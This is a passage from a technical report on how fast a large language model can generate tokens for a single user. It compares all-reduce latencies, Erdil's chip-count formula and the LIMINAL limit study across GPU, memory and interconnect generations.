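The trip through the switch is shorter than either of these delays. Jiang and colleagues use 250 nanoseconds for one trip between an H200 and its switch. A message from one GPU to another therefore takes about half a microsecond, close to NCCL's constant of 0.6 microseconds. The 12 trips of an all-reduce with NVLink SHARP take 3 microseconds in total.

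Distance accounts for little of this time. A signal travels along a cable at about 5 nanoseconds per metre, so two metres inside a rack take 10 of the 250 nanoseconds. Most of the rest goes to handling the data at either end of the cable. In a prototype that Jiang and colleagues built from programmable chips, a trip took about 360 nanoseconds. The circuits that encode, send and decode the signal took about 280 of these, and the layer above, which manages the message queues, took 80. Packing the chips more tightly would therefore save almost no time, but simpler link circuits or fewer trips could save a lot.

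Shen and colleagues report that their programs come within 7% of the lowest latency the hardware allows. A one-way trip between GPUs takes only a quarter of the programs' 2.37 microseconds, so the GPUs probably spend much of the rest reading and writing their own memory.

### Links inside and outside the rack

NCCL's constants, as PyTorch lists them, show how much slower a hop becomes when it leaves the server:

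| Link | Time per hop |
|---|---|
| NVLink | 0.6 µs |
| PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer | 1.0 µs |
| Network, in a ring | 2.7 µs |
| Network, in a tree | 5.0 µs |

The network row covers both InfiniBand, a network designed for supercomputers, and Ethernet. Hu and colleagues describe how NCCL handles both in the same way when Ethernet supports RDMA. The GPU copies its data into a buffer, and once the receiver has signaled that it has room, a helper program on the host processor instructs the network card to send the data. Over NVLink, a GPU writes to another GPU's memory without using a host processor or network card.

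Ethernet without RDMA is much slower because the data passes through the host's memory on both sides. This helps explain the slow TCP all-reduces in Bhimani and colleagues' first round of tests.

Cable length matters somewhat more outside the rack. Fifty metres add 0.25 microseconds, or 5 to 9% of a network hop by NCCL's constants.

Bandwidth drops by a similar factor. Blackwell GPUs, which succeeded the H100, each have 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth in each direction. The fastest network connection that NCCL 2.27 supports carries 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s, which is one-ninth as much. The ratio was the same for the H100.

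Latency depends most on how many chips can communicate without using the network. AMD's Helios racks now join 72 chips in one scale-up domain, as NVIDIA's do, and Jiang and colleagues expect these domains to grow further. For 64 GPUs in eight servers, the network accounts for 30 of the 45 microseconds estimated with the formula. In a rack with a single layer of switches, an all-reduce over 64 GPUs needs the same 12 trips as one over eight. If each trip takes as long as in an H200 server, the 12 trips still take 3 microseconds. The actual time increases somewhat with group size because each GPU has to check for data or flags from more peers.

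### Why the chips can't work while they wait

In training and prefill, chips can do much of the communication while they compute. If eight H100s processed a 4,096-token prompt with Llama 3 70B, each layer's arithmetic would take about 0.46 ms at full speed, excluding attention over earlier tokens, and its two all-reduces would take about 0.52 ms. If the chips split the prompt into two halves, they can exchange the results for one half while they compute the other. With perfect overlap, a layer would take little more than 0.5 ms instead of almost 1 ms.

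A single token can't be split in this way, and there is no other token to work on in the meantime.

Overlapping one user's all-reduces with another user's computation also gains little. On eight H100s, each chip needs 33 microseconds to read its share of a layer's weights, and the two all-reduces take 30 microseconds by NCCL's formula. Processing the two users' tokens separately means reading the weights twice, which adds 33 microseconds to hide 30. Splitting the batch is worthwhile only when it is large enough that arithmetic, rather than reading weights, takes most of the time.

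A finer method is to send the first part of a result while the chip is still computing the rest. With a large batch, a matrix multiplication consists of many blocks of work that finish one after another. Taneja and colleagues explain that with a batch of one, there are so few blocks that the GPU runs them all at once, leaving hardly anything to send early. Erdil adds that splitting an all-reduce into pieces seems to repeat the start-up time for each piece. For a 16 KB vector, this could hide at most a fraction of a microsecond of data transfer, while adding several microseconds of start-up time. Jiang and colleagues know of no open-source serving system that overlaps tensor-parallel communication with computation by default.

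Chips can, however, read weights while they wait, because the weights don't depend on the token. In 15 microseconds, an H100 can read about 50 MB, which is as much as its cache holds and almost half of its share of a layer in the eight-chip example. With more chips, each share is smaller, so more of it fits in the cache. Erdil estimates that the caches of 35 GPUs could together hold a whole layer of a 70-billion-weight model at 16 bits, so reading could overlap with most of the communication delay. Erdil's own model leaves out this overlap for simplicity.

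When Taneja and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on eight H200s, all-reduces took up 30% of the time per token, even though their software fetches the next weights during an all-reduce where it can.

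## Is there a number of chips beyond which a stream slows down?

In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, worked out how quickly a transformer could process one token with no limit on the number of chips. An operator can split the multiplication of a weight matrix by a batch of tokens along three dimensions, which are the matrix's rows, its columns and the tokens. Halving each chip's share along all three takes eight times as many chips, because each copy of the model runs on four times as many and a second copy takes half of the requests.

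Each chip now reads a quarter as many weights and does an eighth of the arithmetic. It exchanges a quarter as much data, because the vectors are half as long and there are half as many requests. If reading, sending and arithmetic took equally long before, each step now takes a quarter of the time, and the arithmetic units are busy for half of it. The operator gets four times the speed for twice the cost per token, and can then do the same again.

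Steinhardt assumed that only arithmetic, memory bandwidth and link bandwidth limit the chips, that the network can route many small messages at full bandwidth, and that attention takes little work compared with the weight matrices. The main argument leaves out the fixed delay of each exchange between chips, although Steinhardt noted that this delay would eventually matter. An estimate for real hardware included 1.5 microseconds of delay per matrix multiplication. It gave about 0.7 ms per token, or 1,400 tokens per second, for a model like DeepMind's Chinchilla on at least 512 A100s, the GPUs that preceded the H100.

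Erdil asks why, if this is right, companies serve models so much more slowly. They do so because the delay of an exchange grows with the number of chips taking part.

### A formula with a minimum

Erdil's simplest model for several chips gives the time per token on N chips as

layers × reductions per layer × hop time × 2(√N − 1) + weight bytes ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

The first part is the time for exchanges. Erdil assumes the layout with square blocks, so each reduction involves about √N chips, and a ring of that size takes 2(√N − 1) hops. Erdil counts 1 microsecond per hop and four reductions per layer. The second part is the time to read the weights. Erdil leaves out arithmetic because it takes no longer than reading the weights until the batch reaches about 300. Erdil also assumes that the links have unlimited bandwidth.

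As N rises, the reading time shrinks in proportion to 1/N, but the exchange time grows with √N, so at some point another chip costs more time than it saves. To find that point, let R be the time one chip would need to read all the weights, and let H be layers × reductions × hop time. Then

time per token = 2H(√N − 1) + R/N

The slope of this curve is H/√N − R/N². It is zero when

N = (R/H)^(2/3)

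and the time per token is then

3 × H^(2/3) × R^(1/3) − 2H

If R is smaller than H, the best number of chips is one.

Llama 3 70B at 16 bits has 140 GB of weights, which one H100 would take 42.4 ms to read. Its 80 layers with four reductions each give an H of 0.32 ms. The best number of chips is therefore (42.4 ÷ 0.32)^(2/3), or about 26, and a token takes about 4.3 ms, which is 234 tokens per second. Putting other numbers of chips into the formula shows the shape of the curve:

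| H100s | Exchanges | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ms | 42.4 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 154 |
| 16 | 1.9 ms | 2.7 ms | 219 |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 234 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 0.7 ms | 194 |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 102 |

The curve is flat near its peak. Sixteen chips reach more than 90% of the top speed, so few operators would pay for another ten. At 26 chips, each reduction takes about 8 microseconds, more than five times the delay Steinhardt allowed per multiplication.

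Erdil lists the following maxima for H100s. The GPT-4 row uses an architecture that Dylan Patel and Gerald Wong reported in 2023.

| Model | Best number of GPUs | Maximum tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4 | 173 | 56 |

Larger models can use more chips because the number of weights grows faster than the number of layers. They still end up slower.

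### The square-root rule

For large models, the final −2H term is small, so the minimum time per token is roughly proportional to layers^(2/3) × weights^(1/3). Depth therefore affects this time more than width does. Doubling the number of layers doubles the weights and the time per token. Doubling the width quadruples the weights but multiplies the time by only about 1.6.

In the dense models DeepMind trained for its 2022 Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights. Substituting that into the formula gives an exponent of 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 = 1/2. So the time per token grows as the square root of model size, and a model with four times as many weights runs at half the speed.

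Erdil checked the rule against the shortest times per token that Pope and colleagues measured in 2022 for three of Google's PaLM models on its TPU v4 chips. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, took 4 ms. From that time, the rule predicts 11 ms for the 62-billion model and 33 ms for the 540-billion model, and the measured times were 13 and 32 ms. Erdil also started from 400 tokens per second for Llama 3 8B, the fastest speed on NVIDIA hardware in 2024, and predicted 135 tokens per second for a 70-billion model and 56 for a 405-billion model. Both predictions were consistent with the speeds that the leading providers offered.

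This agreement is better evidence for the rule than for the formula. The formula omits several things that should slow large models further, and Erdil warns against reading too much into the agreement because the omissions seem to roughly cancel out.

### What the fuller model adds

Erdil's complete model replaces the 1-microsecond hops with the formula from NCCL, including its fixed 6.8 microseconds per all-reduce. It also adds about 4 microseconds for launching each matrix multiplication. Erdil assumes memory reaches 75% of its rated bandwidth and arithmetic 70% of its rated speed.

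For Llama 3 70B, 320 reductions with a fixed delay of 10.8 microseconds each add 3.5 ms per token, before any data crosses a link. That delay alone is longer than the 3.2 ms per token that the simple formula predicts in total for the 8-bit version on 16 chips, which would be about 310 tokens per second. Erdil's complete model predicts 152 tokens per second for it on 24 H100s, in a comparison of GPU generations that doesn't mention speculative decoding.

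The complete model also covers the KV cache, the bandwidth of the links, pipelines and mixture-of-experts models. When each token uses a fraction 1/s of the experts, chosen at random, a batch of b requests reads on average a fraction

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 experts per layer, so one request reads 8 and a batch of 32 reads about 163. Erdil therefore calculates top speeds with a batch of one.

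The table shows these top speeds next to the settings that Erdil considers the best value. All of the figures assume speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one checks them. To find the best value, Erdil assumes that customers value a token in proportion to some power of the generation speed. He chose the power to match the speeds that providers offered, but the paper gives it as 3 in one place and 4 in another. Costs are based on a rent of $2 per H100 per hour.

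| Model | Top speed (tokens per second) | GPUs | Best-value speed (tokens per second) | GPUs | Batch size | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, 8-bit | 189 | 24 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 122 | 48 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, 16-bit | 199 | 125 | 128 | 23 | 197 | $0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 215 | 14 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |
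| GPT-4, 16-bit | 106 | 460 | 61 | 100 | 213 | $4.53 |

For most of the models, the fastest setup needs several times as many chips as the best-value one. DeepSeek-V3 is the exception, with 54 GPUs in its best-value setup and only 14 in its fastest. 247 requests provide enough work to spread the experts over many chips, but a single request can't use them all.

The DeepSeek-V3 maximum is also the least certain of the five. Erdil uses expert parallelism whenever there are fewer chips than experts, but Liu calculated that tensor parallelism would be more than twice as fast for one request at a time on 16 H20s. The true maximum on H100s may therefore be higher than 215.

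### Why top speed costs more than three times the minimum

The simple formula also implies that the fastest possible stream would cost only three times as much per token as the cheapest, a conclusion Erdil derives and then rejects. At the best number of chips, the exchanges take about twice as long as reading the weights, if the small −2H is ignored, so the chips spend a third of their time reading and calculating and two thirds waiting. If the batch is still the full 300 requests, each token then takes three times as much chip time as it would with no waiting.

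Prices differ far more in practice. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), by the hardware benchmark publisher SemiAnalysis, describes a configuration in which raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Each token therefore cost about thirty times as much at about ten times the speed.

The derivation fails because it assumes the links have unlimited bandwidth. The chips read each weight once for the whole batch, but they have to exchange a separate vector for every request. For Llama 3 70B on eight H100s, 300 requests would add about 38 microseconds to each all-reduce at the bandwidth of NCCL's low-latency mode. Over 160 all-reduces, that is 6 ms per token, nearly as much as the simple formula's total of 6.5 ms per token on eight chips. NCCL's other modes move large messages faster but take longer to start.

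The operator can save this time by reducing the batch, but then each read of the weights serves fewer requests, so the cost per token rises. The 24 H100s that give Llama 3 70B its top speed rent for $48 an hour. At the extreme, if they serve only one request at 189 tokens per second, a million tokens cost about $70, roughly 260 times the best-value price for less than twice the speed. In practice, a few more requests could share the same chips with little loss of speed, so cost doesn't rise quite as steeply with speed as these two points suggest.

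The best number of chips also depends on the batch size. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) measures the same system with two-way and eight-way tensor parallelism. Going from two to eight GPUs cut the time per token from 15.4 to 9.6 ms for a single request, but raised it from 24.4 to 30.9 ms for 128 requests.

### An optimum or a floor

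Erdil's optimum exists only if all-reduces take longer as more chips join. Suppose the time per token is

all-reduces × t(N) + R/N

where t(N) is the time for one all-reduce among N chips. If t(N) keeps growing, there is an optimum, because the saving from each extra chip shrinks towards zero. If t is the same for any number of chips, there is none. Every extra chip makes the stream a little faster, and the time per token approaches a floor equal to layers × reductions per layer × t.

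Even with a constant t, splitting a small model can slow it down. The first split adds all of the all-reduce time, so it helps only if it saves more reading time than that. An H100 takes only about 0.9 ms to read the weights of a 1.5-billion-weight model at 16 bits. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) found that models of this size ran more slowly on several GPUs than on one, while a 14-billion-weight model ran 1.7 times as fast on four.

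Inside a switched domain, where any chip can reach any other through a switch, t is close to constant. Shen and colleagues calculated the shortest possible time for an all-reduce on GB200 GPUs from three measured delays. A GPU takes 0.306 microseconds to read its data from its own cache and 0.792 to write the data to the other GPUs, which then take another 0.306 to read it from their caches. The total is 1.404 microseconds for any number of GPUs, because a GPU can in principle write to all the others at once.

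Their programs came within about 7% of that limit only with two GPUs. With 64 GPUs, they took about 70% longer than the limit for a 128-byte message. The time rose from 1.5 microseconds with two GPUs to 2.4 microseconds with 64.

Taneja and colleagues kept all-reduce time almost constant as the number of H200s increased by having the switch do the adding. Each GPU requests the whole summed vector from the switch and starts fetching it before confirming that the other GPUs are ready. It checks afterwards and repeats the all-reduce if it started too early. In tests with Llama 3.1 8B on eight GPUs, repeats were needed about a third of the time, but they reduced the gain in speed by only 1.6 percentage points. For 8 KB messages, the all-reduces took 2.36 microseconds on two GPUs, 2.39 on four and 2.44 on eight. With the best standard programs, they took 3.36, 4.38 and 5.11 microseconds.

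Sending less data would save little more time at these sizes. *flash-comm* (2026), another all-reduce program, reduced the median latency by 28.8% across 188 message sizes on eight B300 GPUs. But it did not reduce latency for messages of 4 to 16 KB, the size of one request's vector in many models, because fixed work inside the GPU's program takes up most of the time.

A dense model like Llama 3 70B cannot generate a token in less time than its all-reduces take. In a switched domain, a single stream does not need square blocks, so 160 all-reduces per token are enough.

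| All-reduce | Time for one | Floor per token | Highest possible speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCCL's older programs, eight GPUs (estimate) | 15.2 µs | 2.43 ms | 411 tokens per second |
| Best standard programs, eight H200s | 5.11 µs | 0.82 ms | 1,220 tokens per second |
| Taneja and colleagues' design, eight H200s | 2.44 µs | 0.39 ms | 2,560 tokens per second |
| Hardware limit, any number of GB200s | 1.40 µs | 0.22 ms | 4,450 tokens per second |

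These speeds assume that reading weights and all other work take no time, and the measurements used messages smaller than Llama's 16 KB vectors. Even so, the floor fell by a factor of six between the first row and the third, mostly because of software changes.

### Where the optimum lies on current hardware

The small growth in all-reduce time that Shen and colleagues measured implies that adding GPUs would eventually slow a stream down. Between 2 and 64 GPUs, each doubling added about 0.18 microseconds to an all-reduce, or 28 microseconds per token. A single GB200, which reads memory at 8 TB/s, would need 8.75 ms to read Llama 3 70B's weights at 8 bits. On these numbers, the stream would be fastest on about 210 GPUs, about three times the 72 in a rack.

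With real vectors of 16 KB, the optimum can be smaller than the full rack of 72 GPUs. If every GPU receives a copy from every other GPU, the time to receive them grows in proportion to the size of the group. Including that time, at 900 GB/s, lowers the optimum to about 50 GPUs. Using all 72 would be only about 4% slower, and if the switch adds up the vectors, the GPUs don't receive the extra copies. Within a rack, then, the time is better described as levelling off than as reaching a minimum and rising again.

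Going from one rack to two, however, would slow the stream down. For the same model, using 144 GPUs instead of 72 would save 0.06 ms of reading per token, or 0.38 microseconds for each of the 160 all-reduces. But by NCCL's constants, a single hop over the network takes 2.7 to 5 microseconds. The scale-up domain therefore sets the practical limit on the number of chips for this model.

In *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026), a 64 KB all-reduce with NCCL took 3 to 4.5 times as long across nodes as inside one. When the GPUs formed a ring, the time rose from 24 microseconds inside a node to 72 across nodes. With NCCL's newer programs, which use the switch inside a node, it rose from 8.8 to 40 microseconds.

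Better software helps between servers too. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (Singhania and Srivastava, 2025) describes an all-reduce based on recursive doubling. Each chip exchanges sums with partners in successive rounds, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the group size. For messages of 128 KB to 2 MB, this all-reduce was 1.9 to 3.6 times as fast as NCCL, and it made Llama 3.1 405B up to 1.72 times as fast across several servers. A 128 KB message corresponds to about four requests on this model, so a single stream's messages would fall below that range.

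Sometimes a stream slows down beyond a certain number of chips because of the software, and better software removes the slowdown. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) gives decode times for a mixture-of-experts model with a batch size of 128 on 4, 8 and 16 servers. When each token used one expert, the original software took 26.8, 29.9 and 44.5 ms, so four servers were fastest. With a faster all-to-all, the times were 21.7, 19.6 and 19.4 ms, so adding servers no longer slowed decoding. When each token used four experts, decoding still slowed down with the faster all-to-all, from 37.0 ms on four servers to 45.5 ms on 16.

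### The 2025 maxima and the speeds now on sale

Operators have since passed Erdil's maximum for DeepSeek-V3, which was 215 tokens per second with speculative decoding. The developers of vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, report that the cloud company DigitalOcean sold DeepSeek V3.2, a model of the same size, at 230 tokens per second in May 2026, also with speculative decoding. On eight B300s, vLLM's developers measured 125 tokens per second with one token per pass and 234 when the model also predicted an extra token. Running prefill and decode on separate GPUs and predicting three extra tokens raised this to 262.

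That is a small margin for hardware with more than twice the memory bandwidth of an H100, and most services are slower. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Flash (Non-reasoning) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* lists four providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model from April 2026, at 93, 99, 136 and 256 tokens per second.

The fastest GPU result is well above the 2025 figures. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis measured 494 tokens per second for GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion weights, running on eight B200s with TileRT. The best conventional software reached 256 tokens per second, even though it used weights at half the precision. TileRT runs the whole decode phase as a single program on the GPUs and serves one request at a time. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Xiaomi already use it for their premium fast services.

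Erdil assumed that the 6.8 microseconds needed to start each all-reduce were unavoidable, but noted in a footnote that providers might have better programs. TileRT avoids separate launches for both all-reduces and matrix multiplications. vLLM's developers made a similar but smaller change for DeepSeek V3.2, merging programs to reduce the number launched per layer from roughly 33 to a target of about 10. On four GB200s, the speed for a single request rose from 86 to 109 tokens per second.

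TileRT's result came from eight GPUs, although racks of 72 were available. According to SemiAnalysis' figures, GLM-5 reads 42 GB of weights per token at 8 bits, which takes eight B200s about 0.66 ms at full bandwidth. At 494 tokens per second, each token takes 2.0 ms. Even if extra GPUs eliminated the reading time and added no delay, the stream would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

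## How much would faster memory and links help?

In July 2025, Davies and colleagues at NVIDIA Research published a limit study of how fast a stream could run on existing and hypothetical hardware. Their model, LIMINAL, describes a chip by its arithmetic speed, its memory bandwidth and capacity, and the time a group of such chips needs for one collective. On 128 chips with 2025 memory, LIMINAL's limit for Llama 3 70B is about 2,100 tokens per second, nine times the 234 that Erdil calculated for H100s with a simple formula.

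### The time for one token

In LIMINAL, the time per token is

max(arithmetic time, memory time) + exposed time

The memory time is the size of the weights and the KV cache divided by the combined bandwidth of all the chips. Chips can read and calculate simultaneously, so only the longer of the two counts. The exposed time is when they do neither because they are synchronising. For a dense model without a pipeline, it is

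layers × collectives per layer × time per collective

Davies and colleagues assume three collectives per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds in groups of fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds in larger groups. They base these times on interconnects such as CXL, an industry standard for linking processors and memory. They also assume 8-bit weights and limit groups to 128 chips.

The model assumes that chips fetch weights early enough to use their full memory bandwidth. It leaves out program launch time, other software delays, and the amount of data that crosses the links. The last omission makes little difference for one user but matters for many.

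For Llama 3 70B on 128 chips with 4 TB/s each, the two main terms are

80 × 3 × 1.5 µs = 0.36 ms

70 GB ÷ (128 × 4 TB/s) ≈ 0.14 ms

Together they come to 0.50 ms, or about 2,000 tokens per second. (The study's exact figure is 2,059, because it uses slightly different sizes.) Synchronisation takes up more than 70% of the time, so even with infinitely fast memory, the speed would stay below 2,800 tokens per second.

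A chip in LIMINAL is a single 800 mm² piece of silicon. NVIDIA's B200 GPU has two pieces of about that size and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, so 128 of LIMINAL's chips correspond to about 64 B200s. These would fit in one 72-GPU rack.

### From 8 chips to 128

The study gives these maximum speeds for one user, in tokens per second:

| Model | Context | 8 chips | 32 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
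| Llama 3 70B | 4,000 | 486 | 1,200 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,000 | 378 | 990 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4,000 | 86 | 290 | 776 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 128,000 | 80 | 271 | 743 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4,000 | 52 | 196 | 661 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,000 | 52 | 195 | 657 |

With 16 times as many chips, the 405-billion-parameter model runs nine times as fast, but the 70-billion-parameter model runs only about four times as fast. The larger model gains more because it spends more of its time reading weights, the part that extra chips shorten.

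The study underestimates DeepSeek-V3's speed for a single user because it models the chips as reading all 671 billion weights for every token, although one token uses only 37 billion. *Serving Intelligence*, a later talk by Sankaralingam, who co-wrote the study, gives speeds for the model of 522 tokens per second on 8 chips and 2,400 on 128.

The talk also covers newer models, for which it gives a range of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens per second on 128 chips. The memory is still HBM3, so the higher speeds come from the newer models. The table adds each model's number of layers.

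| Model | Layers | 8 chips | 128 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 36 | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48 | 1,300 | 3,800 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61 | 522 | 2,400 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 381 | 2,100 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94 | 863 | 1,900 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 80 | 780 |

On 128 chips, models with fewer layers run faster. Qwen3-235B is faster than DeepSeek-V3 on eight chips because it reads fewer weights per token, but slower on 128 because its 33 additional layers each add three collectives.

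### How close real chips come

Davies and colleagues checked LIMINAL in two ways. First, they timed one multiplication from Llama 3.1 405B on an H100, with a matrix of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers. LIMINAL predicted 146 microseconds, but the GPU took 736. They blame software for much of the difference, because the delay in launching the multiplication was no longer negligible and the GPU often had to wait for data it hadn't fetched in advance.

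The LIMINAL paper also compares the model with a detailed simulator of an unnamed commercial chip. For contexts of 100,000 tokens and batches of 16 or 32, LIMINAL predicted speeds 1.6 to 2.3 times as high as the simulator's. For Llama 3 70B, LIMINAL predicted 1,053 tokens per second and the simulator predicted 463.

Complete systems also fall short of the limit. NVIDIA's *Blackwell Breaks the 1,000 TPS/User Barrier With Meta’s Llama 4 Maverick* reports just over 1,000 tokens per second on eight B200s, using speculative decoding. Sankaralingam's limit is higher, at 1,300, even though it assumes no speculative decoding and chips with half the memory bandwidth.

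The gap is wider for GLM-5. SemiAnalysis calculates that eight B200s could generate 3,047 tokens per second with 4-bit weights if memory bandwidth were the only limit. The best conventional software reached only 256, and SemiAnalysis attributes the shortfall to latency.

### Why LIMINAL's limit is nine times Erdil's

The two models differ in several assumptions. The next table starts from Erdil's simple formula for Llama 3 70B and changes one assumption per row, keeping the earlier changes. Each row except the last uses the number of chips that gives the highest speed.

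| Assumption changed | Chips | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| None (Erdil's simple formula) | 26 | 234 |
| 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit | 16 | 310 |
| Three exchanges per layer instead of four | 20 | 370 |
| Memory at 4 TB/s instead of 3.3 | 17 | 400 |
| Each exchange takes 1.5 µs, however many chips take part | 128 | 2,000 |

The last change accounts for a factor of five. In Erdil's formula, the time for an exchange grows with the number of chips and reaches about 21 microseconds on 128 chips. In LIMINAL, an exchange takes 1.5 microseconds on either 17 or 128 chips.

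Launch delays don't explain the gap, because only Erdil's complete model includes them.

The GB200 measurements by Shen and colleagues mostly support LIMINAL on this point, as long as all the GPUs are in one rack. LIMINAL's figure of 1.5 microseconds is just above the hardware minimum of 1.404 microseconds that Shen and colleagues give. Their own program took 2.4 microseconds on 64 GPUs, and Erdil's formula gives 14 microseconds for the same case.

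The 0.2-microsecond figure for small groups is unrealistic on this hardware, since writing to another GPU's memory alone takes 0.79 microseconds. With two all-reduces per layer, each taking 2.4 microseconds, the estimated speed of Llama 3 70B on eight chips falls only from 486 to about 420 tokens per second, because the chips spend most of their time reading weights.

At short contexts, each layer needs only two all-reduces. On 128 chips, 160 all-reduces of 2.4 microseconds each take 0.38 ms per token, slightly more than the 0.36 ms for LIMINAL's 240 collectives of 1.5 microseconds each. The speed would be about 1,900 tokens per second. LIMINAL's figure for this model is therefore a reasonable estimate of what current memory and links would allow if software could remove every other delay.

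### Faster memory

To isolate the effect of bandwidth, Davies and colleagues increased it from 4 to 120 TB/s per chip on 128 chips. Doubling or quadrupling it raised speeds a great deal, but further increases helped less and less. For this test, they set the time per collective to 0.2 microseconds, although they otherwise assume 1.5 for a group of this size. The choice has a large effect on the result for Llama 3 70B, as LIMINAL's formula shows (in tokens per second, without the KV cache):

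| Bandwidth per chip | 0.2 µs per collective | 1.5 µs per collective |
|---|---|---|
| 4 TB/s | 5,400 | 2,000 |
| 8 TB/s | 8,600 | 2,300 |
| 16 TB/s | 12,200 | 2,500 |
| 120 TB/s | 19,000 | 2,700 |

With very fast links, quadrupling the bandwidth more than doubles the speed. With realistic links, it adds only about a quarter.

The study also considers two specific kinds of memory, keeping its normal 1.5 microseconds per collective. It assumes that HBM4, the generation after the HBM3e in Blackwell GPUs, provides 18 TB/s and 192 GB per chip, and that stacked DRAM provides 30 TB/s but only 36 GB.

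HBM stacks sit beside the processor, so their data travels sideways through a connecting layer. According to *DeepStack* (2026), a study of accelerators with stacked DRAM, those connections limit the bandwidth, and their circuits take up tens of square millimetres. In the accelerators studied, the DRAM sits directly on top of the processor, with vertical connections through the silicon.

The formula gives these speeds on 128 chips with contexts of 4,000 tokens:

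| Memory | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3e, 4 TB/s | 2,060 | 776 |
| HBM4, 18 TB/s | 2,580 | 1,380 |
| Stacked DRAM, 30 TB/s | 2,650 | 1,510 |
| Infinitely fast | 2,780 | 1,760 |

Stacked DRAM would almost double the speed of the 405-billion-parameter model but would make the 70-billion-parameter model less than a third faster. Halving the time per collective would help the smaller model more, raising its speed to about 3,270 tokens per second without any change to the memory.

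HBM4 is now on the market. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, but it consists of two large pieces of silicon, so each piece has only about half the bandwidth that Davies and colleagues assumed. A rack of 72 Rubins can read memory 2.4 times as fast as a rack of 72 GB200s. If each all-reduce takes 2.4 microseconds on both racks, with two per layer, Llama 3 70B would speed up from about 2,000 to 2,300 tokens per second, and Llama 3.1 405B from about 770 to 1,110.

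SemiAnalysis points out that memory bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each GPU generation, while memory latency hasn't improved. Synchronising GPUs with an all-reduce depends on latency, and reading from the GPUs' own caches takes over 40% of Shen and colleagues' minimum time for this step. If only bandwidth kept improving, synchronisation would therefore take up a growing share of the time per token.

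### Faster links

Davies and colleagues also compared 128 chips with eight, using Llama 3.1 405B with a context of 128,000 tokens. They varied the time per collective from 0.2 to 10 microseconds on the 128 chips and kept it at 0.2 on the eight. With HBM3e, the 128 chips were faster across this range. Even at 10 microseconds, the formula gives about 220 tokens per second for the 128 chips, compared with 80 for the eight.

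Faster memory makes large groups more sensitive to slow links, because eight chips then need less help with reading. By LIMINAL's formula, 128 chips are faster than eight as long as a collective takes less than

- about 30 microseconds with HBM3e
- about 4.5 microseconds with stacked DRAM
- about 1.3 microseconds with memory as fast as SRAM

The last comparison is hypothetical, since eight SRAM chips could not hold the model. Davies and colleagues conclude that very fast memory is worthwhile only if collectives take around 1 microsecond.

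*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026), a survey of networks for scale-up domains, sets an easier target of 4 to 10 microseconds per collective. Its example uses 32.8 KB vectors, the same size as Llama 3.1 405B's at 16 bits. With that model's 252 all-reduces per token, communication would take 1.0 to 2.5 ms, limiting the stream to at most 400 to 1,000 tokens per second. That would suit a fast service today but waste much of the bandwidth of stacked DRAM. Several jobs sharing a domain can also slow one another's collectives, according to the survey, which LIMINAL doesn't model.

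Optical links could extend a scale-up domain over several racks, which would let more chips share the memory reads. They don't make each trip between chips faster, because a signal takes about as long to travel through glass fibre as through a copper cable, and converting it to light and back adds time.

For Llama 3.1 405B, going from 72 GB200s to 144 would save 0.35 ms of reading per token, or 1.4 microseconds per all-reduce. If the second rack adds five metres of fibre to each trip, the 12 trips of an all-reduce with NVLink SHARP take 0.3 microseconds longer. The rest of the saving would be gone if the conversion to light and any extra switches added about 90 nanoseconds per trip, which is little compared with the 250 nanoseconds a trip takes inside an H200 server. For Llama 3 70B, the saving is only 0.38 microseconds per all-reduce, so the extra fibre alone would use up most of it.

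### What 10,000 tokens per second would take

Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware could fairly easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second, but that 10,000 would require changes to the models or algorithms, such as smaller models, shorter contexts or ways to generate several tokens in parallel. Sankaralingam says in a talk that the higher goal of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens per second requires new algorithms and more flexible hardware.

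At 10,000 tokens per second, each token takes 100 microseconds. Even if reading weights took no time, each of LIMINAL's 240 collectives per token for Llama 3 70B would have to finish in 0.42 microseconds, or 0.63 microseconds if there were 160. Both times are less than half of Shen and colleagues' minimum of 1.404 microseconds, so these GPUs cannot reach the speeds above 10,000 tokens per second in the bandwidth table.

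A model with fewer layers gets closer to 10,000 tokens per second. At 1.404 microseconds each, 71 all-reduces fit into 100 microseconds, enough for about 35 layers. With its 36 layers, gpt-oss-120b would almost reach that speed if reading weights and all other work took no time. The conclusion of Davies and colleagues seems right for GPUs that generate one token per pass, but it depends on how long GPUs take to exchange data. A machine with faster exchanges would have a different limit.

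### The price in energy

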